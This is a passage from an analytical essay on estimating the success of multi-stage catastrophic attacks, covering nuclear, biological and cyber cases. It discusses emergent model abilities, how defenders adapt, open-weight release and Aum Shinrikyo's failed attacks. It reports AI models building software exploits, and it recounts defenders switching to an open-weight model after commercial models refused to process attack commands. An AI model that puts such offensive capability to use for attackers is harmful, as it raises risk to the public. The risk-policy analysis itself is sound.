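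They also fix the list of tasks in advance. Jones and Tonetti defend this by treating a new method as a new way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox. Critics think such models understate how fast things could change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. A model of attacks with a fixed list leaves out the possibility that someone finds a way around the hard step.

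### All-or-nothing scores

Machine-learning researchers have debated a closely related question, whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which larger models had but small ones lacked, and which could not be predicted by extending the trend from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from the researchers' choice of score.

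The product rule also applies to a model's answer, which is a string of tokens (words or parts of words), because many tests count the answer as correct only if every token is right. If the answer has five tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and his colleagues counted correct digits in addition problems, scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a pass mark can have the same effect, because a score that improves smoothly appears to jump when a test records only whether it is above some threshold.

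Later work found jumps that persist under a different score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, tested them on 12 sets of questions, and compared the results with each model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. The two examination sets showed the same threshold when Du and colleagues used a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results are evidence that improvement can start suddenly, but not that models leap from failure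 to mastery.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a more abrupt improvement in small language models. They tracked ten differently initialised copies of each model size through training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing of the rise varied randomly between copies, but it came earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers copied the relevant attention patterns (which control what parts of the text a model draws on) from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

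These models had at most 410 million parameters, and the researchers mostly tested one narrow skill on one example at a time. A step in a real attack probably requires many such skills. If each skill appears at its own random time, the reliability of the whole step could still rise smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still cannot tell which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

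Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their argument settles little about attack chains. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they do not claim all-or-nothing scores are wrong to use, only that the apparent unpredictability can disappear under a continuous score. Partial credit makes sense in an addition test, because a model that gets four of five digits right is close to being able to add. But a biological plot that completes four of five stages may harm nobody. Since the harm comes from completing the whole chain, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, and a jump in it would have real consequences for victims even if the underlying abilities improved smoothly. This applies less well to cyberattacks, since an intruder who never reaches the intended system may still leave with passwords worth selling.

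Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose an all-or-nothing score. Their lowest proposed cyber threshold would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They argue that this is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. To prevent one lucky run from triggering this requirement, they specify that the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single successful run is enough to meet that condition.

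Such a threshold also gives little warning by itself. A model that is 90% reliable at each of 32 steps has about a 70% chance of failing all ten runs, which would give it the same score as a model that can't get past the first step. The average number of steps completed distinguishes the two, since the first model averages 8.7. A developer who wants to forecast the jump needs both the completion rate and the average number of steps, measured at a fixed computing budget. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with no completions at one budget may complete the chain at a larger one.

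## Dependence, repeated attempts and alternative routes

In most of the examples so far, every attacker had the same chances, one try at each step and one route to the goal. Real attackers vary in skill, can often try again, and sometimes find a way around a step they cannot do. Any of these differences can change the chance of success by a factor of ten or more, usually upwards.

### When one success predicts the next

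Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives $0.5^5$, or about 3%. But the strong half completes the chain 59% of the time ($0.9^5$) and the weak half almost never does, so the actual success rate across all attackers is about 30%.

As in the earlier example of a hundred groups, the product rule still works if each factor covers only the attackers who passed the previous steps. Half of all attackers pass the first step, and nine in ten of those belong to the strong half. Their average chance at the second step is therefore 82%, and it rises to about 89%, 90% and 90% at the remaining three:

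$$0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.89 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.30$$

A paediatrician made the same mistake after two babies in one family, the Clarks, died. As Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts, the paediatrician multiplied the chance of one crib death, roughly 1 in 8,500, by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But there is evidence that such deaths run in families, so a second is more likely after a first.

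Dependence can also lower the odds of success. In *Atomic Obsession*, a sceptical book about nuclear dangers, Mueller (2010) points out that a terrorist group may choose bomb-makers for their loyalty over their competence, which helps it stay hidden but makes the bomb less likely to work. Suppose half of all groups recruit for loyalty and have a 90% chance of keeping the secret and a 10% chance of building the device, while the other half recruit for skill and have the reverse odds. Multiplying the average chances for the two steps, 50% each, gives a 25% chance of success, but each group's actual chance is 9%.

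One remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each kind of attacker and add up the results. Righetti does this for biology by dividing potential attackers by training into three groups, each with its own chances of having the laboratory skill and of trying an attack. Anterola and colleagues use the correct conditional formula for cyberattacks, but acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages and do not vary the step probabilities by type of attacker.

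Dependence also means that risk can jump suddenly without a last bottleneck. The weak attackers above face five hard steps. If all five are hard for the same reason, such as having no experienced person to ask, a model that supplied the missing advice could raise the chance of success at every step from 10% to 90% at once, and the chance of completing the whole chain from 0.001% to 59%. Olvera's list of difficult biological stages is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the stages are difficult for different reasons.

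### Trying again

An attacker with a 10% chance at a step who can try it 20 times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If the attacker loses little by failing, a step like this takes ten tries on average, which uses up time and money, but it stops very few people who keep going.

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on whether a failure destroys earlier progress. If an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can retry just the failed step needs 50 step attempts on average to finish, while one who must start over after every failure needs about 111,000.

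Failure can also end the project, because it alerts the police or uses up something the attacker cannot replace. Let $p$ be the chance that a try succeeds, and $d$ the chance that a failed try ends the project. The chance $S$ of eventually passing the step is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing, surviving the failure and succeeding later:

$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

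For a step with $p$ at 10% and no limit on the number of tries:

| Chance that a failure ends the project | Chance of eventually passing the step |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

So the same 10% step can hinder some attackers much more than others. Mueller compares cocaine smugglers with terrorists who have one nuclear device. By one estimate, 35 to 70% of the cocaine sent from South America never arrives, and the trade is still profitable. Terrorists who had spent everything on a single bomb would find those odds much harder to accept.

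The table also suggests that AI could help in a way that a test of success rates per try would not detect. Suppose a model let people make their mistakes in private, so that each failure had a 5% chance of ending the project instead of 20%. Their chance of getting past the step would nearly double, even if each try still worked only one time in ten.

The 88% figure holds only if every try has an independent 10% chance of success. If half of all attackers have a 20% chance each time and the other half can never do the step, the average success rate on the first try is still 10%, but only 49% succeed within 20 tries. Repeated attempts don't help someone who fails for the same reason every time, so an analyst needs to know why people fail at a step as well as how often.

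### Other ways to the same harm

Where several routes lead to the same harm, an attacker fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent and route $j$ works with probability $P_j$, the chance that at least one works is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - (1-P_1)(1-P_2)\cdots(1-P_m)$$

If an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for the start of a network intrusion, where the intruder can deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw. With invented success rates of 30% and 20% for those two routes, the chance of getting in is 44%.

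The formula assumes that the attacker can try every route. A group with the money or time for only one has only that route's chance of success. Routes also tend to share steps. Suppose there are two ways of obtaining a component, each with a 50% chance, and both lead to the same final step, which works 10% of the time. Treating these as two independent routes with a 5% chance each gives a total of almost 10%. The correct total is 7.5%, which is the 75% chance of getting the component multiplied by the 10% chance that the final step works. Adding more ways to get the component could never raise the total above 10%. The important steps for the last-bottleneck argument are therefore those that every route has to pass through.

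An attacker can also buy, hire or steal what they cannot make, which replaces one step with several others. The earlier chain had six steps with a 95% chance of success and one with a 1% chance. If the attacker can pay someone else to do the hard step, they might have a 50% chance of finding a supplier, a 50% chance that the supplier is competent, and a 50% chance that the supplier is not an informer. Those three chances multiply to 12.5%, so the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.7% to about 9%. Measuring only whether attackers could do the hard step themselves would miss this increase.

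Outsourcing replaces a technical problem with one of trust, and researchers who study nuclear terrorism are pessimistic about it. Mueller expects accomplices to demand ever more money or to report the plot to a government offering a reward. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, found that none of the known cases of stolen bomb material seemed to have involved a real buyer or come close to a sale. Buyers and sellers each had reason to fear that the other was a swindler, a killer or a government agent. Bunn adds, however, that competent thieves with real buyers may be the ones who don't get caught. A failure of trust also tends to end the project, so the attacker may get only one try.

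The option to buy also changes how much uplift a model provides. If a model raises the chance of doing the hard step unaided from 1% to 10%, it adds little for an attacker who already has a 12.5% chance of succeeding by buying instead. For someone with no money or contacts, the same model makes success at that step ten times as likely.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that listing many alternative routes can inflate the estimated probability of success. Ten independent routes, each given a 10% chance, make success look 65% likely. If the true chance for each is 1%, the overall chance is just under 10%.

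### The multiple-stage fallacy

The opposite error is to list so many steps that the resulting probability is bound to be small. This is known as the multiple-stage fallacy, a term associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 75%.

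Arbital allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August. The mistake was in the later factors. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he first looked, and Silver did not allow for this when he gave even odds for the last two. People find this hard to correct for even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. They also prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, overlook ways of skipping a stage, and, if they are sceptical to begin with, are tempted to add stages. Yudkowsky concludes that the method is "doomed" and that people should not use it.

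The programmer Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to adjust later probabilities far enough when imagining that earlier steps succeeded, and that an early version of his list had too many categories for "other" failures. But he defended the method because writing out the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the habit of overlooking things that could go wrong. He noted that businesses estimate the share of visitors who become customers this way, and do much better than by guessing the total.

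Leaving out real steps is as serious an error as inventing them. If a project has eight steps at 90% each, its chance of success is 43%, but a planner who thinks of only four will expect 66%.

Kaufman's business example works partly because companies can count how many people pass each stage. Nobody has such counts for catastrophic attacks, so analysts have to estimate the probabilities. If they assign 50% to every step, the result depends only on how many steps they divide the project into. Ten steps give a probability of one in 1,024, while dividing the same project into twenty gives about one in a million. Analysts can check their numbers by estimating a broad stage directly, then estimating its parts and multiplying them. If the two answers disagree, at least one set of guesses is wrong.

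### Twenty barriers against three stages

The same problem arises in a long dispute about nuclear terrorism. Mueller lists 20 barriers to the plot that experts generally consider most likely, in which terrorists get bomb material with the help of corrupt insiders, build a crude device and smuggle it to a target. If they had an even chance at each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous, they would succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts. With a one in three chance at each, they would succeed once in about 3.5 billion.

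Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, divided the task into three stages. A group first acquires a weapon or the material for one, through outside theft, insider theft, black-market purchase or a gift from a state. He estimated how often groups would choose each route and how often each would work, which gave an average success rate of 20%. He then put the chance of making a working bomb at 40%, and of delivering and detonating it at 70%.

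| | Mueller | Bunn |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | 20 | 3 |
| Chance at each | 50% | 20%, 40%, 70% |
| Ways of acquiring a bomb or material | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.0001% | 5.6% |

With two capable groups, each 30% likely to make a serious attempt in a given year, Bunn's model gives a 3.4% chance of a nuclear attack per year and 29% per decade. He offers these inputs as "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own.

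Per attempt, the two answers differ by a factor of about 59,000, but the disagreement looks smaller when it is spread across the individual barriers. Terrorists would need an average chance of 87% at each of Mueller's 20 barriers, instead of 50%, to match Bunn's total, or about 1% at each of Bunn's three stages to match Mueller's. Few people could say with confidence whether the right figure for a barrier like "nobody nearby becomes suspicious" is 50% or 87%.

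Part of the gap comes from what counts as a barrier. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, argues that some of Mueller's steps would be complete before an attempt to acquire material began, so the chance of completing them within an attempt is 100%. He considers others unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumes that the authorities would be in pursuit, but Allison says that nobody had reported the material missing in any of 18 documented seizures. However, the thefts Mueller counted were far too small for a bomb, and a larger loss might be easier to notice, which weakens Allison's evidence. Removing five barriers would still improve Mueller's odds only to about one in 33,000.

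Dependence could account for much more. Mueller tried to choose barriers that were effectively independent, and argued that any remaining dependence could not change his conclusion, since even a thousandfold correction to one in 3.5 billion leaves one in 3.5 million. But if, as in the five-step example, half of all groups have a 90% chance at each barrier and half have 10%, the average at every barrier is still 50%. Groups would then succeed 6% of the time on average, slightly more often than in Bunn's model. Mueller would presumably answer that no terrorist group has a 90% chance at most of these barriers, but that claim needs evidence about terrorist groups, which multiplying the probabilities doesn't provide.

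Retries have a similar effect. Two tries at each barrier would raise the chance of success in Mueller's estimate from one in a million to one in 315, and three tries would raise it to one in 14. But many of his barriers concern secrecy and loyalty, where one failure would probably end the plot. Mueller also considers repeating the whole project. With even odds at each barrier, a hundred attempts would have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing any success, and he expects each foiled plot to show defenders which weaknesses to fix.

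Bunn's inputs are no better established than Mueller's. He counted three to six known acquisition attempts in 15 years, which implies that each of two groups has a 10 to 20% chance of trying in a given year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15% instead lowers the risk per decade from 29% to 16%. His estimates of the chance that an attempted theft succeeds are also judgements, because none of the confirmed thefts appeared to be the work of terrorists. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called his calculation detailed and plausible, but noted that Bunn concedes the model isn't definitive.

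*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) concludes that no meaningful number exists for the risk of nuclear terrorism, and that models are best used to find out where experts disagree. It cites annual probability estimates ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. The gap is enormous, but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the lower one is Mueller's estimate per attempt and the higher one is Allison's estimate per decade, which works out at roughly 7% a year.

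No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon in the 20 years since Bunn published his model, but this is weak evidence against it. If his inputs had stayed correct, the chance of 20 years without a detonation would have been about 50%, and governments have improved nuclear security in the meantime. The record is much stronger evidence against the physicist Richard Garwin's 2007 estimate of a 20% chance per year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. If he had been right, the chance of 19 years without such an explosion would have been about 1.4%.

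### An adversary's choices treated as chance

Bunn's model gives each route a fixed share of attempts, although he expects terrorists to choose the one they think most likely to work. The American government's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a larger computer model covering 28 biological agents, treated terrorists' choices in a similar way. It represented an attack as an event tree, a branching sequence of stages, and used experts' estimates of the probability of each branch, including those that depended on the terrorists' decisions.

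A committee of the National Research Council, reviewing the model in 2008, called this a "fundamental problem". Terrorists can observe a country's defences and adjust their plans, so their choices can't be treated as random events in the way natural disasters can. The committee wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would specify what attackers want, know and can do, then work out what they would choose.

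Starting from Bunn's numbers, suppose that better guards halve the success rate of outside theft, from 20% to 10%. If the share of attempts using each route stays fixed, the chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear attack falls from 5.6% to 5.0%. But a group that always picks the most promising route would already have chosen insider theft, which has a 30% chance of success, so its chance of carrying out a nuclear attack stays at 8.4%.

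Fixed shares can also understate the danger from a new tool. If a tool raised the success rate of outside theft from 20% to 60%, the chance per attempt in a model with fixed shares would rise from 5.6% to 7.8%. But the group that picks the best route would switch to outside theft, and its chance would double from 8.4% to 16.8%.

The National Research Council accepted experts' probability estimates for technical matters, but objected to relying on them exclusively to predict an intelligent opponent's decisions. A defender who doesn't know what an attacker prefers may still reasonably assign a 20% probability to one route and 30% to another. But it is a mistake to keep those figures after changing how hard the routes are.

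The committee found a related mistake in how the model handled repeated attacks. Besides containing mathematical errors, that stage of the model assumed that a second attack would take place under the same conditions as the first, whereas the committee believed that one attack would change every assumption and parameter in the model. The committee recommended dropping the stage and merging others, keeping only as many as the model needed to give realistic results. It also advised against basing any decisions on the model until the department had corrected these and other faults.

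## A model in which defences respond

So far, the probabilities in an attack chain have mostly changed because attackers got better tools. But some of them depend mainly on what defenders do, such as whether a company trains its staff to spot malicious emails or installs security updates promptly. A protective measure that defenders strengthen or move as attackers gain ability is an adaptive defence. To include such measures, split the product in two:

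$$P = (a_1 \times \dots \times a_k) \times (d_1 \times \dots \times d_m)$$

If the attacker has succeeded at everything earlier, each $a$ is the chance of completing the next step and each $d$ is the chance of getting past the next defence.

Suppose a new AI model doubles two of the $a$'s, so that $P$ quadruples. Defenders respond by cutting one of the $d$'s from 0.4 to 0.1, which returns $P$ to its original value. If the risk of a successful attack was 0.1% a year before the model appeared and the response takes a year, the risk during that year is 0.4%, so the delay adds 0.3 percentage points. If the defenders had finished a year before the model appeared, the risk in the year before its appearance would have been 0.025%.

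More generally, if AI multiplies a small yearly risk by $k$, then

$$\text{cost of delay} = \text{baseline risk} \times (k-1) \times \text{years of delay}$$

Defenders would find it much harder to offset the sudden removal of a last bottleneck. When a step goes from 1% to 95%, $k$ is 95, so a year's delay adds 9.4 percentage points to the risk and a month's delay adds 0.8. To cancel the rise, defenders would have to cut the link at 0.4 to about 0.004.

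### Holding one link

Defenders can choose which stage to strengthen, and it doesn't have to be one where AI helped the attacker. If AI helps mainly with planning a biological attack, as Olvera argues, defenders can concentrate on the physical stages, where a better model is least useful for getting past defences. A single stage that stops 999 attackers in 1,000 keeps the whole chain's chance of success at or below 0.1%, however good attackers become at the other stages.

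Attackers can also improve their chance of success at each step only up to a limit. A 50% chance can at most double, and once every $a$ has reached 100%, a better model can increase the number of attempts but not the attacker's chance at those steps. A defender can cut the chance of success at a step tenfold and then, at least in theory, tenfold again.

Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling one link in the chain, the enriched uranium that the weapons depend on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that this physical bottleneck made nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation.

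Holding a link is much less useful if attackers can go around it. Suppose an attacker's best route succeeds 10% of the time and the next best 4%. Defenders make the first route ten times as hard, cutting its success rate to 1%. The attacker switches to the second route, so the risk falls only 2.5-fold, from 10% to 4%. To get the full tenfold reduction, defenders must also make the second route four times as hard and bring any other route above 1% down to that level.

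Game theorists study this problem with Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker learns it, then picks the best response. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) explains that the defender's best plan may be to randomise, for instance by choosing which targets to guard each day with set probabilities. The attacker then knows the odds but not which target is unguarded today. It is pessimistic to assume that attackers are this well informed. A real group may not know that its second route has become the better one, or may already have spent its money on the first. In either case, the tenfold hardening is worth more than 2.5-fold.

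Patching a software flaw can give attackers a new way to exploit it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies model releases using a game in which an attacker can build an attack on a flaw independently, or wait for the official patch and compare the old and new versions of the program. The two routes are close substitutes in the paper's calibration, so making the second faster or slower barely changes the results.

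AI can also weaken a defence directly. A patch protects only the computers whose owners have installed it. Landolt and colleagues use an industry figure of about 63 days for the average time to fix a known flaw. If owners install a patch at a steady rate over 63 days, an attacker who needs 30 days to exploit the flaw will find about half the machines still exposed, while one who needs one day will find 98% exposed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports exploits built from public fixes within hours, by one laboratory and with one open-weight model. It is less clear whether real attackers have become faster. The survey cites Mandiant's finding that the time to exploit has turned negative, but also data from the security company VulnCheck showing a flat share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure.

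In the worked example, a model that also raised the chance of getting past the defence from 0.4 to 0.8 would increase the risk eightfold. Defenders would then have to cut the risk by a factor of eight just to return it to its original level.

Defenders may also wait for harm before they act. This is tolerable with email fraud, where each failure does little damage, but with a rare and catastrophic attack, it means they respond only after the catastrophe.

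### Adapting to a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main places where defenders can act. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Many existing policies act on the first two stages, by limiting what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation means reducing the expected damage while taking the capability and its spread as given.

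They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal sends AI-written emails to trick a company's staff into giving up sensitive documents. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails and let very few people open the documents (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). In the earlier formula for yearly harm, $N \times P \times h$, avoidance mostly lowers the number of attempts ($N$), defence lowers the chance that each one succeeds ($P$), and remedy lowers the harm from a success ($h$).

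Remedies are especially valuable against attackers who switch routes. A hospital's backup generator works just as well no matter how intruders got into the power company's network.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling models will get harder as they become cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Controlling all models at a fixed level of capability would eventually mean supervising very small organisations, and perhaps individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. Their paper is a framework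 for generating ideas, and they don't claim that the measures they list would work.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this work the "adaptation buffer". It is the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Toner thinks that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls so fast. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. If she is right, defenders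 can restrict access to AI only temporarily, and they should use that time to strengthen another link in the attack chain.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, so that defenders can start work sooner. When Toner wrote, she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens.

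For cyberattacks, several groups have estimated how long the buffer lasts by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research organisation Epoch AI, reached a similar figure using the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *SoK* gives a longer delay of about a year before open-weight models could find and confirm software flaws at expert level.

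Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, so that they could secure their systems before comparable tools spread. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In the same article, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which came out in August, built complete exploits for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On that benchmark,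 the buffer had lasted about four months. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, which is a reason to want independent tests. Similar results on one benchmark also don't make the two models equal overall.

Open-weight release usually ends the buffer permanently. If the leading developer publishes its best model as soon as it is ready, defenders have only the time they gained by forecasting its capabilities. If a trailing developer publishes an equivalent model, the buffer is as long as that developer's lag, whatever the leader does.

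Some people who can download a model still can't run it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it in July 2026. But Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, which leaves out most small groups until someone makes a smaller version.

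Publishing a model's weights can also speed up the defence. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models refused to process the real attack commands, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that whether open release lowers the overall risk this way depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. A model could therefore be acceptable to publish in a well-prepared society but not in an unprepared one. However, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that defenders who stop paying for a hosted model have to pay for computing, engineering and checking the results, and a cheap model that raises many false alarms may cost them more overall.

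When the buffer ends, the change in risk depends on whether the defence is ready, how much of the rise it cancels and whether it lasts. The table continues the example in which AI multiplies a yearly risk of 0.1% by four, with time measured from the day the capability becomes widely available.

| Defence | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Extra risk over three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
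| None | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9 |
| Cancels the whole rise, a year late | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Cancels the whole rise, on time | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Halves the risk, on time | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| On time, but attackers gradually get around it | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

If defences don't respond, the risk jumps and stays high. A complete but late defence turns the jump into a brief spike, and a complete and timely one prevents any rise. If attackers slowly find other routes, the jump becomes a gradual rise. The late defence and a partial one add the same total risk over three years, but the partial defence keeps adding 0.1 percentage points each year after that.

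### Whether defenders can finish in time

Commey works out the chance that a head start is of any use. A developer gives selected defenders a model $\tau$ years before publishing it. They benefit from the exclusive period only if they deploy their protection before publication, and before attackers get a comparable model from somewhere else. If defenders finish at an average rate of $\mu$ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of $\lambda$, with both waiting times random and independent, then

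$$\text{chance of a useful head start} = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

If defenders need two years on average ($\mu = 0.5$) and attackers need three months ($\lambda = 4$), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. Making it longer hardly helps, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. If the defenders also needed only three months, a one-year head start would succeed half the time. So a developer who promises defenders a year can't tell how much it will help until someone measures how fast they deploy protection.

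Commey's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. He also warns that withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers, because a state agency may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign equivalent while a small software project waits for access.

Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts, partly because their attacker can't get the new model elsewhere and stays one generation behind until it is published. When both sides get each new model at once, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in their game rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders end up hardly better off. Both sides have to find the flaw, but the attacker then only has to build an exploit, while the defender has to write, test and ship a patch and wait for people to install it. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early lowers the frequency to 0.27. That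 head start, about five and a half months, is within AISI's range for how far open-weight models lag. But the success rates in the game came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers.

Five months is very little time for a public institution to respond. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they accept that AI may create problems faster than society can respond. A fixed delay also leaves more risk when AI improves faster. If defenders cancel each doubling of a risk a year late, the risk settles at twice its original level when AI doubles it every year, and at eight times that level when AI doubles it every four months. If defenders cancel only some of the doublings, the risk keeps growing until attackers' success rates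 at each step approach 100%.

The best reply is that defenders can start before the model exists. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a "narrow window" for deliberate preparation, while the threats from open-weight models are still fairly limited. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses and plans for recovering from large cyberattacks. Bernardi and colleagues add drills for restarting a power grid. Defenders can do all of this without knowing which model an attacker will use. If a measure takes two years to put in place and the buffer lasts six months, work has to begin 18 months before the capability appears. Starting on the day it appears would add 0.45 percentage points to the risk in the worked example.

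This reply is weaker for defences that depend on knowing the details of an attack. Nobody can write a patch for an undiscovered flaw, although a company can prepare to install patches faster. Toner herself does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also raises the possibility that someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer and would have to rely on the defences they had already built.

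## Past weapons programmes and terrorist attempts

Most of the probabilities so far have been invented. The few groups and states that have tried to make biological or chemical weapons provide some evidence about which steps stopped them and whether removing one obstacle would have been enough for them to succeed.

### Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult that grew out of a yoga studio founded in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), more than $1 billion in assets. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the most detailed study of its weapons. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. They did more interviews for a second edition, published in English and in Japanese (*オウム真理教*, 2012). Seiichi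 Endo, who had run the biological programme, declined to talk to them.

In 1990, after its candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election, the cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it around Tokyo in 20 to 40 releases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the cult noticed. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed tonnes of material meant to spread anthrax, again without killing anyone.

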